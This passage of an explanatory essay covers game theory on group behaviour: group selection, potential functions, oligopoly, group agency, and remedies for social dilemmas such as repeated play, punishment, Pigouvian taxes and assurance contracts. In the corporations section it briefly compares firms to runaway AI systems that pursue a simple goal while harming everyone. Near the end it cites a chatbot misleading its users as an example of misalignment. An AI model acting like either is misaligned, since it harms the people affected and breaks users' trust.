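Groups compete with each other, as individuals do, and a group of cooperators can outgrow a group of defectors. Suppose two villages are the same size, with 90 per cent cooperators in one and 10 per cent in the other, and people meet only within their own village. After one generation, the share of cooperators falls from 90 to 84 per cent in the first village and from 10 to 2 per cent in the second. But the first village's average payoff is 2.89 and the second's is 1.29, so the first grows more than twice as much. Across both villages, the share of cooperators rises from 50 to 59 per cent.

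If the villages stay separate, cooperators will still disappear from both. For cooperation to last, the population has to keep forming groups with different proportions of cooperators, for instance because cooperators leave together to start a new village. This is Hamilton's idea in another form. In the example, a cooperator meets another cooperator 82 per cent of the time and a defector meets a cooperator 18 per cent of the time, so *r* is 0.64, well above the 0.43 that cooperators need when they are half the population.

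Hens in crowded cages often peck one another to death. In the 1990s, William Muir selected hens for breeding by the performance of their whole cage instead of choosing individual birds. The yearly death rate fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent between the second and fourth generations. Cancer is a similar case. Selection among the cells of one body favours cells that multiply freely, but bodies that keep their cells under control have left more descendants, which is why most people live for decades without fatal cancer.

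Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group win, which doesn't necessarily make its members better off. Alexander gives farming as another example. He thinks it may have made people's lives worse but spread because farming societies could overpower hunter-gatherers. People may also use cooperation within their own group to fight other groups.

### Telling selection from choice

A bad outcome that persists is not in itself evidence of selection. Alexander imagines a country in which all citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. He admits that the example is contrived. Critics add that family members would be unlikely to kill one another for complaining at dinner, so they could agree in private that the rule was absurd and then tell their friends. Whether the rule lasts or collapses depends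 on what citizens expect of one another, as with the bracelets in the previous section.

Selection requires that people or organisations behave differently, that their behaviour can pass to others, and that the behaviour affects how widely it spreads. Observers can check each of these conditions. Alexander discusses the Christian movement Quiverfull, whose members have as many children as possible. If its families had eight children each and everyone else had two, it would grow from 2 per cent of the population to more than half in three generations. But the movement's own literature reports that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay in the movement, and it would shrink.

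Records that follow individuals can separate selection from choice, even when both would change the group's average by the same amount. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch* gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do. Suppose the average rises from 10 hours a week to 15. Every scientist may have gone from 10 hours to 15, either because they worked out that it would benefit them or because they copied successful colleagues. But if half always spent 5 hours, half always spent 15, and the first half lost their jobs, selection explains the whole increase, since nobody changed their hours.

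Some of Alexander's other examples look more like choice. Governments that compete for business have deliberately cut the average corporate tax rate from 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent, and those that kept higher rates did not disappear. Many of the same governments tightened their pollution rules over the past half-century, although those rules also impose costs on business.

Science may be a better case. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath argued in 2016 that selection keeps research methods poor. In their model, laboratories with careless methods publish more and so train more of the next generation, who continue to use those methods, and standards fall even though nobody cheats. They also found that studies in the behavioural sciences had been no better at detecting small effects in recent years than in the 1960s. Selection would explain this, but so would researchers knowingly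 running studies that are too small because journals accept them.

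## Whether the aggregate has a goal of its own

A group can keep producing results that its members dislike without having a goal of its own. A football team that loses every match, for example, need not be trying to lose. Yet people often talk as if such a group wanted these results, saying that the market wants growth or that an arms race demands more missiles. Game theorists can say exactly when a group acts as if it were maximising something, and groups in social dilemmas often do, but it takes further argument to show that such a group really has a goal.

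### Potential functions

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the idea its standard form in 1996 with the potential function, which assigns one number to each outcome of a game. When a single player switches strategies, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players take turns improving their own payoffs, the number rises at every step, so the group behaves as if it were trying to raise it. The players stop only at an outcome where nobody can raise the number by switching alone.

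In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, let the potential be 0 when both players cooperate. If Row then defects, Row's payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential rises to 2. If Column defects as well, Column's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the potential rises to 3. The numbers are the same if Column defects first.

| Outcome | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
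| Only one defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

The two players act as if they were maximising a single function, called the potential, which ranks the outcomes in the reverse order of their total payoff. In the example in *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a player always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so the potential is the number of defectors.

The players' behavior does not show that the pair aims to harm itself. Row's payoff always equals the potential plus 3 if Column cooperates, and the potential minus 2 if Column defects. Column's cooperation therefore raises Row's payoff by 5 relative to the potential, and Row's cooperation does the same for Column. Neither player controls the amount the other adds to their payoff, so it does not affect what they do and the potential leaves it out.

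If we remove the gifts and make each player's payoff the potential itself, each gets 0 if both cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Both players still defect, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both of them. The two games have the same potential and lead to the same behaviour, but only the first is a social dilemma. So even if we know exactly what a group acts as if it were maximising, we can't tell whether its members lose by it.

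### What the herders maximise

The herders on the pasture also have a potential function. If *X* is the total number of animals and *x* is the size of each herder's own herd, it is

120*X* − ½*X*² − ½Σ*x*²

where Σ*x*² means the sum of the squares of all the herds. When five herders had 12 animals each and Marta added a thirteenth, her earnings rose by 47. The function also rises by 47, although the herders' total earnings, which are 120*X* − *X*², fall by 1.

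The *X*² in the formula for total earnings is the loss from crowding. With *n* equal herds, Σ*x*² equals *X*²/*n*, so the potential includes ½(1 + 1/*n*) of that loss. This share is 100 per cent for a single owner, 75 per cent for two herders, 60 per cent for five and just over half for 59. If five herders increase their combined total from 60 animals to 100, the potential rises from 5,040 to 6,000 while their total earnings fall from 3,600 to 2,000.

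If the animals arrived one by one, and we added up what each earned on the day it arrived, the total would be about 120*X* − ½*X*². The herders' function comes to the same total when there are very many herders. The half appears because the sum reflects that a late animal earns less because of those already there, but leaves out the harm it does to them. Each herder is only trying to earn more. None has this sum as a goal, and probably none has ever calculated it.

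Robert Rosenthal had shown in 1973 that congestion games have potentials too. Braess's 4,000 drivers act as if they were minimising the total fixed minutes on their routes plus half the minutes that depend on traffic. When the link opens, that quantity falls from about 220,000 minutes to 160,000, but their combined travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

### What an oligopoly maximises

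The pasture formula also describes a market with a few large sellers. Suppose that several firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and that the price is 120 minus the total amount they sell. Each firm then has the same payoffs as a herder. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, starts from two simpler cases. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if somebody were maximising social welfare, although each firm in it pursues its own profit. Slade asked whether a few firms that react to one another also behave like a single maximiser, and worked out the conditions under which they do. (Bergstrom and Varian, in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*, had raised the question in 1985.)

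When payoffs change smoothly, Monderer and Shapley's test for a potential is whether a small expansion by one firm changes the other's gain from expanding by the same amount, whichever firm expands. This market passes because every unit sold lowers the price by 1 for everyone. The test fails if, for example, a famous brand's advertising makes its imitator want to advertise more, while the imitator's advertising makes the famous brand want to advertise less.

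Unlike a pasture, this market has customers, who benefit from low prices. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay is ½*X*² in total. Adding the firms' profits of 120*X* − *X*² gives a total welfare of 120*X* − ½*X*². With *n* equal firms, the potential is a weighted average of that welfare, with a weight of (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the firms' joint profit, with a weight of 1/*n*. So the more firms there are, the closer they come to acting as if they were maximising welfare. Fifty-nine firms earn only 236 between them, the same as 59 herders, but their customers gain 6,962, which nobody receives on the pasture. Total welfare in the market is therefore 7,198 out of a possible 7,200.

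Slade also showed that equilibria that are not maxima of the function are unstable in nearly all cases. For example, suppose two firms each spend $100 on advertising, and each does best to go above or below $100 by twice as much as the other does. At $100 each, neither wants to change. But this equilibrium is not a maximum, because the function falls if either firm moves away from $100 alone and rises if both move up or down together. If one firm spends $101 by accident, the other's best reply is $102, the first then wants to spend $104, and they carry on until they run out of money.

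### The competitive market

A competitive market is the best-known case of a group that acts as if it had a goal nobody holds, and in this case the outcome is good. Economists have proved that such a market reaches an outcome that is not Pareto-dominated, a result called the first welfare theorem. The theorem assumes that all buyers and sellers take prices as given, that everything people care about has a market, and that buyers know what they are getting. Under these conditions, a baker who wants an income and customers who want cheap bread contribute to an efficient result that none of them has in mind.

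Those conditions exclude most of the dilemmas in earlier sections, because there is no market for clean rivers, fish in the open sea or a campus without TikTok. The theorem also allows outcomes in which some people starve, since such an outcome is not Pareto-dominated if feeding them would make anyone else worse off. But the theorem does show that it isn't a fault in itself for a group to act as if it were pursuing a goal that none of its members holds.

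Economists often model the whole economy as one "representative" consumer, whose choices match everyone's choices added together. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, warns against treating this consumer's preferences as the group's. In 1984, Michael Jerison found an example in which two people's combined purchases exactly matched those of a single rational consumer. That consumer preferred the first of two situations, while both people preferred the second. Whenever the consumer chooses one bundle of goods over another affordable one, at least one of the two people must be satisfied with the choice. But different choices in a series can satisfy different people, and the series can leave both worse off.

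### Groups that maximise nothing in particular

Many games have no potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins a penny from Column if the coins match, and Column wins one from Row if they don't. The loser can always gain 2 pennies by switching. If the loser switches each time, the players are back where they began after four switches, and their gains add up to 8. A potential would have to rise by 8 over those switches and still end at its starting value, which is impossible, so the players' switches can't be steadily raising any common quantity.

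A group without a potential can still end up with an outcome that is worse for every member than another they could have reached. Suppose that in matching pennies, showing heads also earns the other player 10 pennies. Players can't affect the bonus they receive themselves, so the only equilibrium is still for each to show heads half the time, and each gets 5 pennies on average. If both always showed heads, Row would get 11 and Column 9. Both do worse at the equilibrium, even though there is no quantity that the pair acts as if it were maximising.

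*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan et al., 2010) showed that every finite game is the sum of three parts. The first part has a potential. In the second, the "harmonic" part, the players' incentives to switch moves form a cycle, as in matching pennies. The third, the "nonstrategic" part, consists of payoffs that players can't affect by their own choices, such as the gifts above. What people do depends only on the potential and harmonic parts, but how well off they end up depends on all three.

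In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) used this result to score games by how close they are to having a potential. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and matching pennies 0. They generated a million games with random payoffs for each of several sizes, and the average score fell as they added players or options. They then let simulated players learn from experience in a sample of the games. Play rarely settled down in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly did in games above 0.6. Among games modelled on real markets, Tullock contests and ordinary auctions scored much higher than auctions in which the losers also pay, and play settled down only in the higher-scoring games.

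Even a small asymmetry can remove the exact potential. If Column got 2 instead of 1 from mutual defection in Yildiz's prisoner's dilemma, no function would match both players' gains exactly. The number of defectors would still be what Yildiz calls an ordinal potential, because it would go up whenever a player gained by changing their own move. But many other functions would do the same, so picking one as the group's goal would be arbitrary.

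Real populations can also be inconsistent in ways that a single rational person isn't. Kirman explains that consumers who each choose consistently may together buy bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, and later buy B when they could have afforded A. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a population has a representative with the same kind of preferences as its members only under strong restrictions on those preferences.

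This can go wrong when members differ in patience. Suppose two partners make decisions by adding up what each option is worth to them. One values a dollar a year from now at 50 cents and the other at 90, and each partner's discount rate is the same every year. Between $100 now and $130 next year, they take the $100, because a dollar next year is worth 70 cents to them on average, which makes the $130 worth $91. Between $100 in ten years and $130 in eleven, they plan to wait, because the impatient partner hardly values either sum at that distance and the patient one's preference decides. When the ten years are up, they take the $100 after all, although neither partner would have changed plans if deciding alone.

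### From "as if" to agency

A hanging chain has no goal, but it settles into the shape with the lowest potential energy, so an engineer can find that shape by solving a minimisation problem. Potential functions in game theory are useful for a similar reason. Slade (1989), in *The Fictitious Payoff Function*, used one to turn the hard problem of finding an equilibrium among several firms into an ordinary problem with a single maximiser.

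The philosopher List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and acts on its environment to make things more as it would like them. Each herder meets all three conditions, but the herders as a group don't. Nobody on the pasture keeps track of the potential or tries to raise it. If the government limited the total to 60 animals, Marta might protest or cheat to protect her own income.

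Groups also don't plan ahead to reach the maximum of their potential function. In the earlier stag hunt with two hunters, the potential is 0 if both hunt the stag, −1 if only one does and 2 if both hunt hares. A pair whose goal was to maximize the potential would give up the stag. Real hunters who already hunt it together have no reason to, because either would lose by switching alone. This doesn't prove that the pair has no goal, since simple animals also get stuck in places they could leave with a little foresight. But it does mean that the potential predicts only changes made by one hunter at a time, and hunters who could talk to each other might not make even those.

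On a more generous test, the herders might count as a single agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts as an agent anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" when we treat it as one, and somebody who knows the herders' function can predict what they will do if, say, the price of milk rises. On List's stricter test, we have reason to think that a group is an agent if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one. The herders fail this test because each herder's wish for income already explains everything that the function predicts. List reaches the same conclusion about workers on strike and villagers who provide a public good together, since the agents are still the individuals.

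### Groups that form judgements of their own

Some groups do pass this test. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can hold views that differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors have agreed that their company should build a factory if and only if demand will be strong and the site is safe.

| | Will demand be strong? | Is the site safe? | Should we build? |
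|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. A company that has to justify its plans to a bank or a court needs consistent answers. If the directors vote only on the two reasons and accept the conclusion that follows, the company builds the factory even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Any procedure that guarantees consistent answers will sometimes overrule a majority on at least one question.

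A company like this has records of what it takes to be true, official aims, and employees who act on both. Economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, by attributing goals and beliefs to them. List concludes from this that we are provisionally justified in thinking these organisations really have them. Disagreement among the members doesn't count against this if we still need the group's goals to explain what it does.

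Not everyone accepts that such groups are anything more than their members. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, which starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions. A sceptic could say that the three directors' choices explain the factory decision, since each of them chose to follow a voting rule. This works for one decision, but it is harder to explain in the same way why a firm has followed one strategy for fifty years while its entire staff has changed.

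### Corporations as optimisers with alien goals

In 2017 the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang both compared corporations to the runaway AI systems that some researchers fear, which would pursue a simple goal even if this harmed everyone. For corporations, in this comparison, the goal is profit. A firm that can't cover its costs closes, and shareholders can replace managers who neglect profit, so decent people may do things for a firm that none of them would choose to do alone. The comparison has some support in philosophy. Christian List suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a selfish, rational agent better than any human does.

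Corporations are also much better candidates than the pasture for having a goal of their own, because they plan and resist constraints. A firm that expects a new regulation can lobby against it, look for loopholes or move abroad.

But at least some people in a corporation usually share its goal. Shareholders generally want profits. If a company makes them richer by poisoning a river, the conflict is between the shareholders and the people downstream. Firms also differ in how strictly they pursue profit, because a firm with few rivals can afford to give some of it up.

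The comparison fits best where a company goes against the wishes of its own shareholders. Suppose that 1,000 people own equal shares in a company and all live near its plant. Dumping waste would raise its profits by $1 million, or $1,000 per owner, but would do each owner $1,500 worth of harm. Managers who maximise profit would dump the waste, leaving every owner $500 worse off. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve what shareholders want, which may differ from the highest market value, and suggested letting them vote on such questions. In this example, the owners would vote unanimously against dumping. The company has a goal that none of its owners shares, but they can change it by voting, whereas fishers on the high seas have no such procedure.

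### The economy as an organism

The economist John Gowdy makes a similar claim about the whole economy in *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis*. Gowdy argues that when people took up farming some 10,000 years ago, their economies began to operate like organisms whose needs came before those of the people in them. The human population grew from a few million to more than 200 million by about 2,000 years ago, while most people's health and quality of life declined. Gowdy compares farming societies with colonies of leafcutter ants and termites, which also farm, divide up their work and live in enormous numbers. He attributes the similarity to the economics of producing surplus food, and doesn't believe in a conscious "hive mind".

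The comparison with ants leaves out why a colony acts like an organism. Most worker ants have no offspring, so their genes survive mainly through the queen's, and natural selection has acted on whole colonies for tens of millions of years. It can't act on the world economy in the same way, because there is only one and it has no offspring. Gowdy's argument is stronger for early farming societies, which did compete. Selection among them explains why productive societies spread, as in Alexander's example of farming, but that doesn't mean any of them had a goal.

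The world economy also doesn't behave as if its goal were to produce a surplus. People in rich countries have taken much of the benefit of rising productivity as free time, and they now work far fewer hours a year than people did in 1870. They also have too few children to replace the workforce. Nobody directs the economy as a whole, either. Kirman notes that the standard model of a competitive market doesn't specify who adjusts prices, since everybody in it takes them as given. Many agents in the economy do have goals, including governments and very large companies, and some of them profit from the results that others complain about.

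## What changes the outcome and what each remedy costs

A group can escape a deficient equilibrium without having a goal of its own, but only if something changes what its members gain by defecting. They may meet again, fine one another, pay a tax or sign a contract. Each of these replaces the game with a different one, but has drawbacks or leaves part of the problem unsolved.

### Meeting again

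Suppose the two players in the first section's prisoner's dilemma play it repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. Both follow the strategy that Nash described to Flood and Dresher, now called Grim. They cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is the chance that there will be a next round, multiplied by how much the players value a payoff one round later as a share of the same payoff now. If the chance is 60 per cent and the share is 90 per cent, δ is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

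A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 in this round, a gain of 2, but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Discounted by δ per round, those losses add up to 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if that sum is at least 2, so δ has to be at least one half. The threat of permanent defection is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can't do better than defect too.

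The same calculation works for larger groups. In the four-player public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens once and then loses 12 a round, so δ must again be at least one half. With a hundred players and the same multiplier, the free rider gains 19.68 and δ must be at least 0.62. That is not much higher, but the other 99 players would have to notice a single free rider and then stop contributing, which would punish all of them even though they had done nothing wrong. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) emphasises that cooperation in large populations depends on who meets whom, what people know about one another and which punishments they can use.

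Grim also ends cooperation permanently after a single defection, even a mistaken one. If two players using it each defect by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, their cooperation has about an even chance of ending within 35 rounds. More lenient strategies survive mistakes better but punish deliberate defection less.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not rule out worse outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than they could guarantee for themselves, which is 1 in this game. With a δ of 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate only every second round and average 2 each. In another, Column always cooperates and Row defects every second round, so Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. Column accepts this because the alternative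 is 1 in every round. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium for any δ.

The players therefore have a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will either follow Grim or always defect. Whether Grim is worth trying depends on how likely the partner is to follow it:

| Weight of the next round (δ) | Chance of a Grim partner needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
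| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016; journal version 2018) pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. In most of the games, players knew the probability that each round would be the last. By their seventh game, 14 per cent of people cooperated in the first round if cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent if it could. The figure was 56 per cent in games where Grim, the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then always defecting, was a better choice than always defecting against a partner equally likely to do either. About two-thirds of the choices came from experiments run by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results hold without them.

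Cooperation varied widely around these averages. It was very common in one version with small temptations and rare in another, where a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what the two could have gained by cooperating. Both versions had cooperative equilibria. People also responded more to the chance of another round as they gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10 to 90 per cent increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth.

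### Paying to punish

A group can penalise a member who defects instead of abandoning cooperation. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in 2002 with the four-player game. After seeing what the others had given, each player could spend tokens to punish any of them, and each token spent took three from the person punished. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by not contributing, so the other three can make free riding a losing choice by spending 5 tokens between them, which takes 15 from the free rider.

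Fehr and Gächter put people into new groups after every round, so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishing a free rider cost the punisher tokens, and any improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefited strangers, so a selfish player would never punish. More than four-fifths of the participants still punished somebody. In the last round with punishment, over three-quarters of people gave at least 15 tokens, whereas in the last round without it about three-quarters gave 5 or fewer.

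Punishing people who don't contribute is a public good, like enforcing the rules of a commons. Andrews calls it "second order cooperation" in *Who Punishes?*. A group could also punish people who contribute but leave the punishing to others, but someone would have to bear the burden of that too.

It also matters whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, this time in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In every city, some participants punished people who had given as much as they had or more. In some cities they punished these people as harshly as free riders. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in four of the cities:

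| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Revenge is a likely reason, because people who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. The students also punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students are too few to establish what causes this pattern, but it suggests that private punishment works best where courts and police already work well, and so is a poor substitute for them.

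Punishment can raise contributions without leaving people richer. If three players give everything and one gives nothing, the four end the round with 116 tokens between them. Spending 5 tokens to punish the free rider destroys another 15, which leaves 96. The group gains only if the punishment leads the free rider, or others who might have copied them, to give more in later rounds.

Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues measured the net effect of punishment in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including the size of the group, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In their first set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and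 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In a second set with new combinations of features, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

Those averages combine very different results. Among the 20 combinations in the second set, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether players could talk was over three times as useful as any other factor for predicting punishment's effect, and longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. The damage a player could do per token spent hardly helped to predict the effect. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 other people to forecast the results, and none did better than the statistical model.

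These findings fit the earlier laboratory work on commons, in which the most successful groups talked first and then chose their own fines. However, Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that such games differ greatly from real problems like vaccination or recycling.

### Charging for the damage

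A government can tax defection to discourage it without relying on anyone's anger. When eleven herders keep 60 animals on the pasture, adding one more reduces the value of its owner's other animals by about 5.5 and that of the other herders' animals by about 54.5. A tax of 54.5 per animal makes the owner bear the full loss. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes in 1920.

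With a tax of *t* per animal, each of the eleven herders keeps (120 − *t*)/12 animals. At 54.5 that is about 5.5 animals each, or 60 in total, which is the best number for the group. How the herders fare depends on where the money goes:

| Per herder | No tax | Tax, revenue spent elsewhere | Tax, revenue returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before tax | 100 | 327 | 327 |
| Tax | 0 | 298 | 298 |
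| Refund | 0 | 0 | 298 |
| **Final income** | **100** | **30** | **327** |

The refund has to be a fixed sum. If the government pays it out per animal, the refund cancels the tax. If the government instead divides whatever it collects equally among the herders, each gets back an eleventh of their own payment, so the tax has to be 60 instead of 54.5 to have the same effect.

Without a refund, the herders are right to oppose the tax, even though it more than triples what the pasture earns. They would also be right to oppose a private owner taking over the pasture and charging 54.5 per animal. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that in a simple model of free access, the people who work a resource are always worse off once an owner charges them for it, unless they are compensated. This may explain why people defend arrangements that waste most of what a resource could earn.

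Weitzman's conclusion depends on the model. *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource* (de Meza and Gould, 1987) describes several cases in which everyone who loses free access is better off even without compensation, sometimes even if the new owner also gains monopoly power. Weitzman also showed that people overuse sites of average or better quality when access is free, but *Free access vs private ownership* (de Meza and Gould, 1985) finds that poor sites may attract either too many users or too few.

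The tax doesn't have to be exactly right. At 30 per animal, the herders would keep 82.5 animals and earn about 3,094 before tax, and at 80 they would keep about 37 and earn 3,056. Both are far more than the 1,100 they earn with no tax, and not much below the maximum of 3,600. But the government has to count the animals and collect the money. If that cost 500 a year, it would be worth doing for eleven herders, who lose 2,500 by overgrazing, but not for two, who lose only 400. And where no government has authority over all the users, as on the high seas, nobody can impose the tax.

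### Promises that bind only if others sign

People can sometimes solve the problem by contract, without a government. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a plain that will flood unless the residents build a dike six feet high. A resident who helps build a successful dike gets 900, and one who lets the others build it gets 950. If the dike is too low, a resident who helped loses 100 and one who didn't gets nothing.

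As in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, people may not contribute because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to benefit from what others contribute. An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted effort. The mayor asks for pledges and starts work only if enough residents sign, so a resident who signs when too few others do gets 0 instead of −100. Crowdfunding sites do the same when they refund everyone if a project misses its target.

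Residents are still tempted to free ride, because 950 is more than 900. The mayor can remove the temptation by agreeing to build the dike only if every resident signs, since then nobody can have it without helping. But then a single refusal stops the project. If each of a hundred residents is independently 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance that all of them will is only 37 per cent. There are also equilibria in which the dike never gets built, because a resident who expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by signing.

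Tabarrok's solution is that if the project fails, those who signed receive a bonus. Suppose the project needs every resident to sign and the bonus is 10. Signing is worth 900 to a resident if all the others sign, and 10 if somebody else refuses. Refusing is worth 0 in both cases. Signing is now the dominant strategy, so everybody signs and nobody has to pay the bonus.

This works perfectly only if the organiser knows what the project is worth to people, who have reason to hide it. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", as Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) recounts. Tabarrok analysed an organiser who wants to make a profit and knows only that people's valuations of the project are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a large group, the project then succeeds about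 half the time, even if it costs nothing to produce.

Bonuses help in experiments. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects worth about 600 to the group. With refunds alone, 43.5 per cent of projects reached the target. A bonus of 20 per cent of each pledge raised this to 60.5 per cent, and a bonus only for pledges in the first minute raised it to 67 per cent, although the difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance. Even with the early bonus, a third of the projects failed, although all were worth more than they cost.

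A project that needs several owners to sell their property has a similar problem, because those who hold out can earn more than those who sell early. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which, once people had some practice, projects got enough sellers nearly twice as often when there was a bonus for failure. Tabarrok, who invented these bonuses, took part in many of the tests, so results from other researchers would be useful.

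### Teams that share everything they produce

The tax works because the government can count each herder's animals. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) proved that if people can observe only what a team produces, and not what each member did, no way of sharing out the whole product gives everyone the right incentive.

Suppose two partners put in efforts of *e*₁ and *e*₂ and produce *e*₁ + *e*₂. An effort of *e* costs the partner who makes it *e*²/2. If they split the product equally, each gets half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at an effort of ½. Together they produce 1, and each ends with ½ − ⅛ = ⅜. If both chose an effort of 1, they would produce 2, and each would end with 1 − ½ = ½.

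Changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. If one partner receives everything, that partner chooses an effort of 1 and the other does nothing. Their combined gain is then ½, compared with ¾ from an equal split.

More complicated rules fail as well. Suppose both partners choose an effort of 1, and one considers cutting it to 0.9. That would lower the partner's effort cost by 0.095 and reduce the product by 0.1. To prevent it, the rule must cut that partner's pay by at least 0.095 when the product falls to 1.9. But nobody can tell which partner slacked, so the rule must cut the other's pay by at least 0.095 too. Their combined pay would have to fall by at least 0.19, but there is only 0.1 less to share. With more partners, the gap is wider. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves this failure for any rule that depends only on total output and always distributes all of it, as long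 as output and the costs of effort change smoothly.

The partners can do better if they are willing to give up some of the product. Suppose each gets 1 if together they produce at least 2, and otherwise neither gets anything. If one chooses an effort of 1, the other does best to do the same, and both end with ½. They give up nothing in this equilibrium because they always meet the target. But as with the dike, neither working is also an equilibrium, since one partner alone would have to put in effort worth 2 to earn 1.

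The threat is also hard to believe, because if the partners produced 1.9, both would rather share it than throw it away. They could promise it to an outsider instead, and Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly different people an advantage over partnerships. But the outsider would then gain when the team fails, and could offer one partner 1.2 of the 1.9 to work slightly less. The outsider and that partner would both profit at the other partner's expense.

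Some teams can avoid the problem altogether. Rasmusen (1987) studied teams whose members dislike risk. Such a team could agree that if output falls short, a coin toss will decide which partner pays the other. Both partners fear having to pay, but the team as a whole loses no money. Working together for a long time also helps. A partner who slacks while the other chooses an effort of 1 gets ⅝ instead of ½ in that round, but only ⅜ in every later round if cooperation then ends. Slacking therefore gains the partner ⅛ once and loses them ⅛ in each later round, so the partners can sustain full effort if the next round counts at least half as much as this one, just as in the prisoner's dilemma.

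### Who sets up the remedy

Setting up a remedy is itself a public good, because someone has to draft the rules, persuade the others and find a person to enforce them, and everybody benefits whether or not they helped. The tax with refunds would raise each of the eleven herders' income by 227 a year, or about 2,500 in total. If arranging it takes 300 worth of work, no herder would gain enough in the first year to justify doing it alone. If it takes 200 worth, any of them would gain by doing it, but each would rather somebody else did, which is a volunteer's dilemma.

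This second problem can be much easier than the original. If the eleven herders share the 300 equally, each pays about 27 once and gains 227 every year. People also seem willing to join a good system when one is available. In an experiment reported by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues in 2006, people could choose between a community with punishment and one without, and nearly all eventually moved to the one with punishment. However, the experimenters had set up both communities, so the participants didn't have to.

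## The argument that a group can be misaligned with all its members

Some groups never set up a remedy, and others set up one that fails, so a deficient equilibrium can last for years. Some writers say that such a group is misaligned with its own members. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it does something other than what people want from it, as a chatbot does if it misleads its users. The argument for applying the word to groups has four premises:

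1. Some games have deficient equilibria.
2. Some important human interactions have the structure of these games.
3. The people involved, with the institutions they actually have, end up at or near a deficient equilibrium and stay there.
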